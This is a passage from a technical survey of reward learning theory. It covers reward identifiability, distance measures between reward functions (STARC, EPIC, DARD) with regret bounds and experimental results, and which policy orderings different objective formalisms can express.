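A narrower language reduces ambiguity without adding data, because it excludes some of the rewards that could explain the observed behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that its negative results may not hold in a restricted language, because each relies on a pair of rewards that the restriction might exclude. But as Skalse and Abate stress in their work on sensitivity, the true reward must then belong to the restricted set, and this is hard to ensure.

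The assumption is false whenever the expert cares about outcomes that the action does not determine. A darts player, for example, scores by where the dart lands, not where they aimed. In the slipping example, suppose the expert gets 5 for reaching B and nothing for a slip. A learner that considers only state-action rewards may correctly find that an attempt is worth 4 on the first floor. It would still use 4 on the more slippery floor, and so calculate that persistent trying returns 5.33 when the true return is 3.33. The learner would therefore keep trying when it should stay.

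Demonstrations from a single environment cannot reveal this mistake, because a reward that depends on the next state can be replaced by its average for each state and action, and the averages explain the expert's behaviour equally well. Adding a second environment can reveal it, because a state-action reward assigns only one value to an attempt, and that value cannot be both 4 and 2.5.

The assumption that rewards depend only on the state is easier to refute. With n states and k actions, a soft-optimal policy has n(k − 1) independent action probabilities. A state-only reward has n values, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the policy, so only n − 1 degrees of freedom affect behaviour. For a known β, most policies are therefore not soft-optimal for any state-only reward.

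An engineer can work around the restriction by adding information to the state. For example, a state that records that the agent has just arrived in B could give a reward of 10, which is worth 5 after one more step of discounting at 0.5. Skalse and colleagues accept this workaround for task design, but point out that it may not help someone learning from data, which may not include the extra states. The same issue arises with rewards that depend on history.

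### What optimal actions reveal about the environment

Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies the reverse problem of inferring the transition probabilities, or transition model, from the optimal actions for every reward in a language. Two transition models are equivalent if they give the same optimal actions in every state for each of these rewards. Here a richer language leaves less ambiguity because it provides more ways to test the model.

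Rewards that depend on the next state usually identify the model completely. If two models assign different next-state probabilities p and q to an action in some state, then, by the same reasoning as in the transfer theorem, each next state can be given a reward so that the expected reward is 0 under p and 1 under q. If that action in that state earns these rewards and all other rewards are 0, every action is equally good under the first model, but that action is the only optimal one in that state under the second. The two models therefore have different sets of optimal actions.

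This argument requires a state with at least two actions. The transition probabilities of a state with only one action can stay hidden only if rewarding visits to that state never makes any action in the environment suboptimal.

State-action rewards leave a whole family of models. Suppose there are n states, and write P(s, a) and Q(s, a) for the rows of next-state probabilities in two models. Batra proves that the models are equivalent exactly when

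Q(s, a) = (P(s, a) + (1/γ)·e(s)(L − I))L⁻¹

for a single invertible n × n matrix L whose rows each add up to 1. Here e(s) is the row with a 1 for state s and 0 elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. L converts the value of each state under the first model into its value under the second.

The slipping environment, with a discount factor of 0.5, has a simple example. In one model, attempts to reach B succeed with probability 0.8 and the agent never leaves B. In the other, attempts always succeed, but on each step in B the agent falls back to A with probability 0.25. Let the rewards be a for staying in A, b for an attempt and c for each step in B. Compared with staying forever, making one attempt and staying whenever the agent is in A afterwards changes the expected return by

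b − 1.8a + 0.8c

in both models. The two models therefore recommend the same action for every choice of a, b and c, although they disagree about what will happen. (The matrix L has rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8).)

Batra shows that equivalent models give each action the same advantage for every state-action reward and every deterministic policy, so the optimal actions also determine how much better one action is than another. If there are n states with m actions each, and all transition probabilities are positive, a model has mn(n − 1) free parameters and can vary in n(n − 1) independent directions without changing any optimal action.

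State rewards reveal even less about the environment. In the slipping environment, trying to reach B is better than staying in A whenever B has a higher reward, however often the agent slips, so state rewards can't distinguish a success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.5. State-action rewards can distinguish them, because the agent may have to weigh the immediate reward for an attempt against the chance that it succeeds.

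Batra's classification assumes access to the optimal actions for all rewards in the language, or at least all those with a unique optimal action in each state. It is still unknown how much a finite set of rewards would reveal. A model that gives the right actions for one language may not do so for a richer one. For example, if the agent earns 1 for every failed attempt, trying is best in the model where attempts sometimes fail. In the model where they always succeed, the agent can never earn anything, so trying and staying are equally good.

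## Measuring how far two rewards are from equivalent

A learned reward nearly always contains some error, so it is rarely exactly equivalent to the true reward. To judge a learning method, a researcher needs to know how far apart the two rewards are and how much the difference affects behaviour.

The usual check is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its return under the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can make a good reward look bad if training fails. It can also miss errors in the learned reward. Suppose a user ranks three places and the learned reward swaps the last two. The agent still goes to the user's first choice, so the reward looks good. But if that place becomes unreachable, the agent will go to the place the user likes least.

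### Why ordinary distance fails

Comparing the rewards number by number would take less computation, but it doesn't show whether they order policies the same way. The usual distance between two lists of numbers, the L2 distance, is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. In the A/B environment, R1 is the list (1, 0, 3), for staying, going and each step in B. Its distance from 100 × R1 is about 313, although both rewards order all policies the same way. The distance between 0.01 × R1 and −0.01 × R1 is only 0.06, although they order the policies in opposite ways. Shaping R1 into the lump-sum reward R2, which is (1, 3, 0), moves it 4.2 away but leaves the return of every trajectory from A unchanged.

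### The STARC procedure

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove these irrelevant differences before they measure anything. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison", and the procedure has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and successor redistribution.
2. Divide the canonical form by its size, unless it is 0 everywhere. This removes positive scaling.
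3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The canonical form must be a linear function of the reward, and it must itself differ from the reward only by shaping and redistribution. One way to get it is to fix any policy π, compute the value V(s) of each state under that policy, and take

C(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s).

Averaging over next states S′ removes redistribution. Shaping with potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the terms that shaping adds to the reward. The result is the advantage of each action over π, the gain from taking that action once and following π afterwards.

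Let π be the policy that always goes to B, and let the discount factor be 0.5. Under R1, A has value 3 and B has value 6, so the canonical form is 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5 for staying in A, 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 for going to B, and 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 for each step in B. Under R2, A has value 3 and B has value 0, and the canonical form is again −0.5 for staying in A and 0 for both going to B and each step in B.

| Reward | Canonical form for staying | After division by size | Distance from R1 |
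|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| R2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 100 × R1 | −50 | −1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 for staying, 0 otherwise | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Two lists of size 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the reward function that rewards only staying is as far from R1 as possible. By the policy-ordering theorem, a STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

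Other canonical forms are possible, such as the smallest member of the class by L2 size. For R1, this member assigns −1/3 to staying and 1/6 to both going and each step in B. Skalse and colleagues prove that this member is always unique and note that it leads to tighter guarantees. One can also choose fairly freely how to measure size and which final distance to use, so STARC is a family of distances.

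### Upper and lower bounds on regret

A distance is useful if it says something about regret, the return that an agent loses, by the true reward, when it follows the learned one. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward R. Suppose an agent switches from π₁ to π₂ because the learned reward R̂ ranks π₂ at least as high. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that every switch of this kind satisfies

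J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d(R, R̂).

The factor max J − min J is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the bound limits the share of the available return that the agent can lose. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that some switch loses at least

L × (max J − min J) × d(R, R̂).

Completeness also requires a distance of 0 between any two rewards if each assigns equal value to all policies. A small distance is therefore sufficient for low regret if d is sound, and necessary if d is complete. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete.

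The environment with one state and three actions shows how this works for distances between 0 and 2. Let the true payoffs be (2, 1, 0). The table gives two STARC distances, one using values for the policy that always takes the first action and the other using values for the policy that chooses at random. The last column gives the largest share of the available return that an agent can lose in one switch.

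| Learned payoffs | Distance, first action | Distance, random policy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| (−2, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the worst switch is from the second action to a policy that takes the first action with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3. Both policies have the same average learned payoff, but the average true payoff falls from 1 to 2/3, a loss of one sixth of the range from 0 to 2. An agent that finds the optimal policy loses nothing, because the first action is best under both rewards, but worst-case regret also covers agents whose training stops at a worse policy.

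The proof of soundness starts with two standardised rewards that differ by at most δ on every transition. The expected return of any policy then differs by at most e = δ/(1 − γ) between them. An agent that moves from π₁ to π₂ can misjudge each policy's return by at most e, so it loses at most 2e. The rest of the proof converts this loss back to the scale of the original reward.

Completeness follows from the geometry of occupancy measures, where the policies that tie under a reward form a flat slice. If two rewards are a positive distance apart, their slices meet at an angle of at least a constant times that distance. The set of occupancy measures contains a small ball, so there are two policies on opposite sides of the ball that tie under the learned reward but differ under the true one, by an amount that grows with the angle.

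All sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are two such distances, where d₁ has lower constant L₁ and d₂ has upper constant U₂. Worst-case regret, as a share of the available return, is at least L₁ × d₁ and at most U₂ × d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) × d₂. Swapping the roles of the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that theirs is "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards. That is a little strong, since two STARC distances that agree up to constant factors can still disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the true reward.

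The uniqueness also holds only within one environment and for one discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.5, the distance between R1 and R2 is 0. At 0.9, the canonical form for staying is −1.7 under R1 and 0.7 under R2, so the distance is 2 after each is divided by its size. Skalse and Abate therefore define a separate family of STARC distances for each combination of transition probabilities and discount factor.

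### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues had earlier proposed a distance that does not depend on the transition probabilities, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. Its canonical form is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′), but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way. The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

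Scaling and shaping don't change the EPIC distance between two rewards, but redistribution can. Because EPIC draws s and s′ independently, it also requires rewards for transitions that never happen. For example, the two earlier versions of R1 assign 0 and 100 to the impossible move from B back to A. If rewards depend only on the two states and all four moves have equal weight, the EPIC distance between these versions is 0.996, while their STARC distance is 0. The large EPIC distance makes sense if the environment may later allow the move, since the best behaviour would then differ between the two versions.

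Gleave and colleagues prove that for the optimal policies of two rewards, the regret is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K measures how well the sample covers what the agents do: no transition may be more than K times as likely under either optimal policy, at any time step, as in the coverage distribution. The bound applies even to environments that the researcher has never seen, provided that K is large enough for them.

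This bound is weak because the factor ‖R‖ can be huge even when policies differ little in return. In the environment where attempts to reach B succeed with probability 0.8, suppose one reward gives 1 for staying, another gives −1, and both give 0 for everything else. If we add 1,000 to both for each success and subtract 4,000 for each failure, the changes average 0, so the rewards still order the policies in opposite ways. But their large entries are identical, which makes the EPIC distance close to 0. Skalse and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that EPIC is not sound in their sense. It is not complete either, because some rewards rank policies the same way in every environment even though they differ by more than shaping and scaling.

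Gleave and colleagues remark that no distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the reward does not depend on the action, then all policies are equally good and regret is always 0. A STARC distance avoids this problem because it changes with the environment, and in the environment above it reduces all such rewards to 0.

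Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected to EPIC's use of impossible transitions for a practical reason. A household robot never teleports across a room during training, so the value that a learned reward gives to teleporting is arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, draws the next states in the canonical form from a model of the environment:

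R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a possible successor of s and S″ a possible successor of s′. The last term can still combine states that do not follow each other. When s and s′ are both A, for instance, S′ can be B and S″ can be A, so even DARD may use the reward for moving from B to A. Skalse and colleagues use such leftover transitions to show that DARD is not complete in some environments. They add that nobody has proved a regret bound for it.

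| Distance | Changes it ignores | Knowledge of transitions | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | scaling and shaping | none | yes, relative to the size of the reward | no |
| DARD | scaling and shaping | a model of next states | none known | no |
| STARC | scaling, shaping and redistribution | samples of next states | yes, relative to the available return | yes |

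### Experiments on learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze, where an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards from numerical labels, comparisons and demonstrations, all generated from a known true reward. Then they trained new policies on each learned reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances below use a mixture of random and expert behaviour as the coverage distribution.

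| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, state-only reward | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, state-action reward | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The EPIC distance separates the two good rewards from the two bad ones in both mazes. It is also fast to compute. In a simpler task, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same rewards took about four hours.

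Wulfe and colleagues found cases where EPIC does worse. In one environment, an agent steers between bouncing balls, and in the other, called Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. These are their results for a coverage distribution of random actions:

| Environment | Source of the reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Labels | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
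| Bouncing balls | Comparisons | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Labels | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Comparisons | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward earned returns of 9.6 and 82.4, so the reward learned from labels was as good as the true one in both environments. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was large in the bouncing balls environment, and in Reacher it was slightly larger than that of the much worse reward. To check the cause, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. In the bouncing balls environment, this reward's DARD distance from the true reward was 0 and its EPIC distance was 0.64.

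DARD ordered the learned rewards correctly, even with a learned model of the environment. But the size of the distance was a poor guide to how much return would be lost. In Reacher, a difference of about 0.01 in distance corresponded to a fall in return of 50. Wulfe and colleagues also warn against using DARD when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as with a robot that moves in tiny steps, because noise in the learned reward can then hide the real differences.

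In the main STARC experiment, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards, rather than learned ones, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the matching STARC distance. The STARC correlation rose to 0.87 when they measured size and distance with absolute values rather than squares. A change of this kind to EPIC lowered its correlation from 0.78 to 0.05, so the way size and distance are measured can matter more than the canonical form.

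In a continuous version of Reacher, STARC distances had to be estimated by sampling. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward that also rewarded approaching a different target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but you couldn't tell from an estimate of 0.90 that two rewards are equivalent. Sampling noise probably explains the excess, since errors in either direction add to the distance.

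All these tests compare a learned reward with a known true one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, recommends using distances to evaluate learned rewards on datasets with true rewards, which avoids the need to train a policy. The true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods instead, arguing that a result is more likely to be correct if several methods agree on it.

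### Comparing rewards with few sampled transitions

A dataset may contain rewards for only a few transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, studied how this affects EPIC. They generated 1,000 randomly shaped versions of a constant reward in an environment with eight states and computed the canonical value of one transition, which should be 0 each time. It was always 0 when the sample included every transition, but the values had a standard deviation of 2.8 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.4 when 77% were missing.

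Nyanhongo and colleagues' alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, averages over the transitions in the sample and adds terms to cancel the remaining shaping. They prove an upper bound on regret for it and report that it did better than EPIC and DARD in seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records. One test was to identify agents from rewards inferred from their behaviour. They left STARC out of their comparison because it requires the value of a policy in every state, which can take about as much computation as the policy training that these distances are meant to avoid. This is a real drawback in large environments, though any fixed policy will do, even a bad one.

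### Low training error and high regret

A reward can fit its data almost perfectly and still produce a bad policy. Gleave and colleagues built such a reward, Mirage, for the maze. It equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot and expert behaviour almost never does, so Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.02 on random data and below 0.001 on expert data. But policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4. On the mixture of random and expert behaviour, which did visit the spot, the distance was 0.40.

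The same thing can happen in the A/B environment. Suppose a log of 1,000 steps has one step of staying in A, and a learned reward matches R1 except that it gives 5 for staying instead of 1. Its average error on the log is 0.004. But under the learned reward, staying forever returns 10 and going returns 3, so the agent stays, which is the worst policy under R1. The STARC distance, which doesn't depend on how often the log contains each transition, is 2.

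Better coverage fixes this. Going remains best as long as the rewards for going and for a step in B add up to more than twice the reward for staying. Under R1 the margin is 1, so errors must remove all of it to change the best policy. If each of the three transitions makes up at least a tenth of the data, such errors must average at least 0.05, which is the result of overrating staying by 0.5 when it makes up exactly a tenth. An average error below 0.05 therefore guarantees the right policy for such data. But no fixed level of error is safe for all data, because staying can be so rare that overrating it barely raises the average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a small error in training can still go with high regret.

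The rewards learned from demonstrations in the maze suggest that this also happens without a deliberately built trap. The learning method trains a policy alongside each reward, and these policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards returned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues infer that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the first policies made but not on those a new policy tries.

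Even with full coverage and unlimited data, a learner can recover the wrong reward if it is built on a wrong assumption about what people are judging. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses comparisons in which people credit a state with the value of what it leads to as well as its own reward. The learned reward that minimises the loss then equals each state's optimal value plus a constant.

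The paper's example has three states, and the agent aims to maximise its average reward per step. State 1 gives a reward of 0, and attempts to leave it for state 2 succeed with a small probability. In state 2 the reward is −1 per step, and the agent can stay or move to state 3, which gives a larger reward and returns it to state 1. If attempts succeed with probability 0.1 and state 3 gives 3, the best policy keeps cycling through the states and gets 0.17 per step. The learned reward is the value of each state, which is 0, 1.67 and 2.83 for states 1, 2 and 3, up to a constant. Cycling would get 0.38 of this reward per step, but staying in state 2 gets 1.67. The trained agent therefore stays in state 2 forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step. Learning the advantage of each action instead would have been harmless, because advantages, unlike state values, preserve the policy ordering.

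## Objectives written in different formalisms

Every objective so far, except the penalised objective for language models, has assigned numbers to transitions and ranked policies by the expected discounted sum of those numbers. Designers also write objectives as logical formulas, long-run averages, or several rewards at once. All of these rank policies, so one way to compare them is by their policy orderings.

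### Comparing expressions from different languages

Two expressions are equivalent in an environment if they produce the same policy ordering there, whichever languages they come from. In the A/B environment, where a policy goes to B with probability p on each step in A, four objectives give these results:

| Objective | Value of the policy | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| R1, discounted | (2 + 4p)/(1 + p) | higher p is better |
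| Formula: "the first step leads to B" | p | higher p is better |
| Formula: "the agent eventually reaches B" | 1 if p > 0, otherwise 0 | all p > 0 tie, and p = 0 is worse |
| Long-run average, with reward 1 for each step in B | 1 if p > 0, otherwise 0 | all p > 0 tie, and p = 0 is worse |

R1 is equivalent to "the first step leads to B", although R1 is a list of numbers and the statement is either true or false. "The agent eventually reaches B" is equivalent to the long-run average. Abel and Ho mention another case, in which some methods represent the whole distribution of future reward but rank policies by its average, as ordinary methods do.

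Adding expressions to a language neither merges nor splits its existing equivalence classes, as long as the old expressions keep their interpretation. Let f(e) be the policy ordering that expression e produces. Two old expressions e₁ and e₂ are equivalent when f(e₁) = f(e₂), and the addition changes neither f(e₁) nor f(e₂). Each new expression joins an existing class or belongs to a new one. In the A/B environment, discounted rewards form three classes. If we add logical formulas, "the first step leads to B" joins the class of R1, while "the agent eventually reaches B" starts a fourth class.

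Enlarging the set of policies can split equivalence classes but cannot merge them. Two expressions that rank a larger set the same way also rank every subset the same way, but two that match on a subset may rank the larger set differently. For example, the payoffs (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) are in the same class until random policies are included.

Allowing policies to depend on history can also make equivalent objectives inequivalent. Suppose there is one state with two actions, a and b, and the discount factor is 0.5. One objective gives a reward of 1 on the second step if the agent has taken a and then b, and the other gives the same reward if it has taken b and then a. Both are reward machines, which are reward functions with a finite memory. A policy that takes a with probability q on every step produces either sequence with probability q(1 − q), so its expected return is 0.5q(1 − q) under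 both objectives. The objectives are therefore equivalent if policies cannot depend on the past. But a policy that takes a first and b on every later step has a return of 0.5 under the first objective and 0 under the second. These returns are swapped for the policy that takes b first and a on every later step.

This split does not occur for memoryless discounted rewards. By a standard result, every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected return, as some policy that depends only on the current state.

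### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest transition. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues summarise their 2021 study of what such rewards can express. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind, they prove that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express.

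A reward function can always express a single desired policy if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that this can be done by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the desired action and −1 otherwise. When several policies are acceptable, a reward function may not be able to express the objective.

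Suppose an agent alternates between states X and Y whatever it does, and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. The task is to take action 1 in exactly one of the two states. Let w and v be the discounted numbers of visits to X and Y, let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in X, and let y₁ and y₂ be those in Y. The four policies have these returns:

| Action in X | Action in Y | Acceptable? | Return |
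|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | wx₁ + vy₂ |
| 2 | 1 | yes | wx₂ + vy₁ |
| 1 | 1 | no | wx₁ + vy₁ |
| 2 | 2 | no | wx₂ + vy₂ |

The actions do not affect which states the agent visits, so w and v are the same for all four policies. The returns of the two acceptable policies therefore add up to w(x₁ + x₂) + v(y₁ + y₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, their returns would have a larger sum, so no reward expresses the task.

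Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to take action 2 in both states. Whether a reward function can express this task depends on what expressing it means. If acceptable policies only have to be better than unacceptable ones, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 is enough, because it gives the three acceptable policies different positive returns and the unacceptable one a return of 0. But if all three acceptable policies must be optimal, no reward function works, because the equality of the sums makes the fourth policy optimal as well.

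Abel and colleagues also describe a task in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies do this, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy. In another example, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They have the same return under every reward, so no reward can express a task in which only one of them is acceptable.

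For any finite environment, they give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the input. It expresses the requirements as linear inequalities in the unknown rewards and solves them. They tested it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to the tasks people want done, but the results show that failures are not limited to a few contrived examples.

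Adding memory can solve the problem. If the state records the agent's previous action, a reward for switching actions at each step ranks both acceptable policies in the X/Y task above both unacceptable ones.

### When preferences reduce to a reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what must be true of a person's preferences for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it.

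They start from preferences between lotteries over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A person prefers one policy to another if, from some length onwards, they always prefer the histories it produces. Four of the conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
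- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms guarantee a utility u for each history such that the person ranks lotteries by average utility. One could then define the reward for a transition as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. The rewards would add up to the right total, but calculating each one might require the entire history.

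A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a transition, let A and B be lotteries over what follows, and write tA for t followed by A. If a reward r and a discount factor γ represent the preferences, then u(tA) = r(t) + γu(A), and likewise for B. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward:

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(u(A) − u(B)).

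Putting t in front of both lotteries thus shrinks the difference between them by the factor γ. To turn this into a statement about preferences alone, move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ:

[u(tA) + γu(B)] / (1 + γ) = [u(tB) + γu(A)] / (1 + γ).

Each side is now the average utility of a lottery. Under the axiom, the person is indifferent between the two. With γ = 1, for example, they do not care whether a coin toss decides between tA and B or between tB and A. The transition t occurs with probability 1/2 in both cases, and it makes no difference whether it delays A or B. With γ = 0.5, one lottery gives tA with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, and the other gives tB with probability 2/3 and A otherwise.

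The axiom also yields a reward. Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. The equation then becomes u(tA) = r(t) + γu(A), which builds the discounted sum one step at a time. Bowling and colleagues conclude that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

They also show that the preferences fix this reward up to positive scaling. The preferences rule out potential shaping because they cover histories of every finite length, including the empty one. Comparisons of trajectory fragments rule it out for the same reason.

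The discount factor in this theorem may be any number from 0 to 1 and may differ between transitions, which Subramani and colleagues note is more general than the usual constant. For example, if the aim is to reach a goal, however long it takes, the reward can be 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 1 before the goal and 0 from then on. The sum over n steps is then the probability of having reached the goal within n steps. A policy that is more likely to reach the goal eventually ranks higher, although this rule breaks ties in favour of faster policies. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh similarly conclude that rational preferences may require a reward multiplier at each transition. A plain sum is enough only if the preferences satisfy a further axiom, additivity.

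The task with states X and Y violates temporal indifference. Action 2 is the better choice in Y if the agent took action 1 in X, but the worse choice if it took action 2 in X. Under the axiom, an earlier transition can shrink the difference between two continuations but not reverse it. The example with an unreachable state instead conflicts with the assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce.

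### The comparison of seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms by the policy orderings they can produce. The policies may be random but depend only on the current state. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ordering that Y can. They determine whether this holds for every pair of 17 formalisms, in both directions. The table describes eight of the formalisms.

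| Formalism | What determines the ranking | An ordering it cannot always produce |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | expected discounted return | reach B eventually, no matter when |
| Reward machine | expected discounted return, with finite memory | reach B eventually, no matter when |
| Limit average reward | long-run average reward per step | prefer one first step to another |
| Linear temporal logic | probability that a formula is true | three policies in strict order |
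| Function of trajectories | average of any number assigned to each trajectory | go left with probability at least 1/2 |
| Function of occupancy measures | any number assigned to each occupancy measure | safety first, speed only to break ties |
| Function of policies | any number assigned to each policy | safety first, speed only to break ties |
| Ordering of occupancy measures | any ranking of occupancy measures | prefer a certain action in a state that is never visited |

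Discounted rewards and reward machines cannot express "reach B eventually" in the A/B environment because their returns change continuously with the policy. The objective requires all policies with p > 0 to tie. A continuous function that is constant for all p > 0 has the same value at p = 0, so staying forever would tie with them too.

Linear temporal logic builds formulas from statements about single transitions, using operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula is either true or false on each trajectory. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces only one trajectory, so its value is 0 or 1. Three such policies cannot all have different values, so linear temporal logic cannot express even an objective that gives them payoffs of 2, 1 and 0.

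Long-run averages have the opposite weakness to discounting. If an agent chooses between two paths that join after one step, a reward on that first step contributes nothing to the average.

Functions of trajectories can produce every ordering of policies that the four formalisms above them in the table can, but they value a policy by averaging over its trajectories, which rules out some orderings. Suppose an agent's only choice is at the start, where it goes left with probability p. If the left and right trajectories have values l and r, the policy is worth pl + (1 − p)r, which is linear in p. This value cannot be constant for p from 1/2 to 1 and lower for p below 1/2. A function applied after the averaging can produce this ordering. For example, if going left has return 1 and going right has return 0, the function can be 1 when the expected return is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

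Some rankings of policies cannot be represented by giving each policy a number. Suppose policies can have every combination of safety x and speed y between 0 and 1, and are ranked by safety first, with speed breaking ties. A function J that represents this ranking must satisfy J(x, 0) < J(x, 1) for every x, so each level of safety has its own interval of values, from J(x, 0) to J(x, 1). These intervals cannot overlap, because every policy with a higher x ranks above every policy with a lower one. Each interval therefore contains a different rational number. But there are only countably many rational numbers and uncountably many levels of safety, so no such J exists.

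Five formalisms can each produce an ordering of policies that none of the other four can: long-run averages, temporal logic, reward machines, functions of a single expected return, and regularised rewards, which include a term for the policy's action probabilities. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms can be optimised efficiently in general, but they do not study this trade-off between expressiveness and ease of optimisation.

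### Equalities that depend on technicalities

Nine of the seventeen formalisms fall into three groups of three, and the members of each group are equally expressive. The proofs use freedoms that a designer may not have in practice.

One of these results is that functions of trajectories are no more expressive than functions of a single discounted return. The proof uses rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so a wrapper function can identify the trajectory from its return and assign it any value. For example, with one state, two actions with rewards 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.1, the decimal digits of the return list the agent's actions in order. A return of 1.011… means that the agent's first four actions had rewards 1, 0, 1 and 1.

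The wrapper has to use infinitely many digits of its input, while a standard computer number holds about sixteen. It may also have to be discontinuous. In the A/B environment, an agent that leaves A after a very long time has almost the same discounted return as one that never leaves. A continuous wrapper would give them almost the same value, so it could not express "reach B eventually". The equality therefore fails if wrappers must be continuous.

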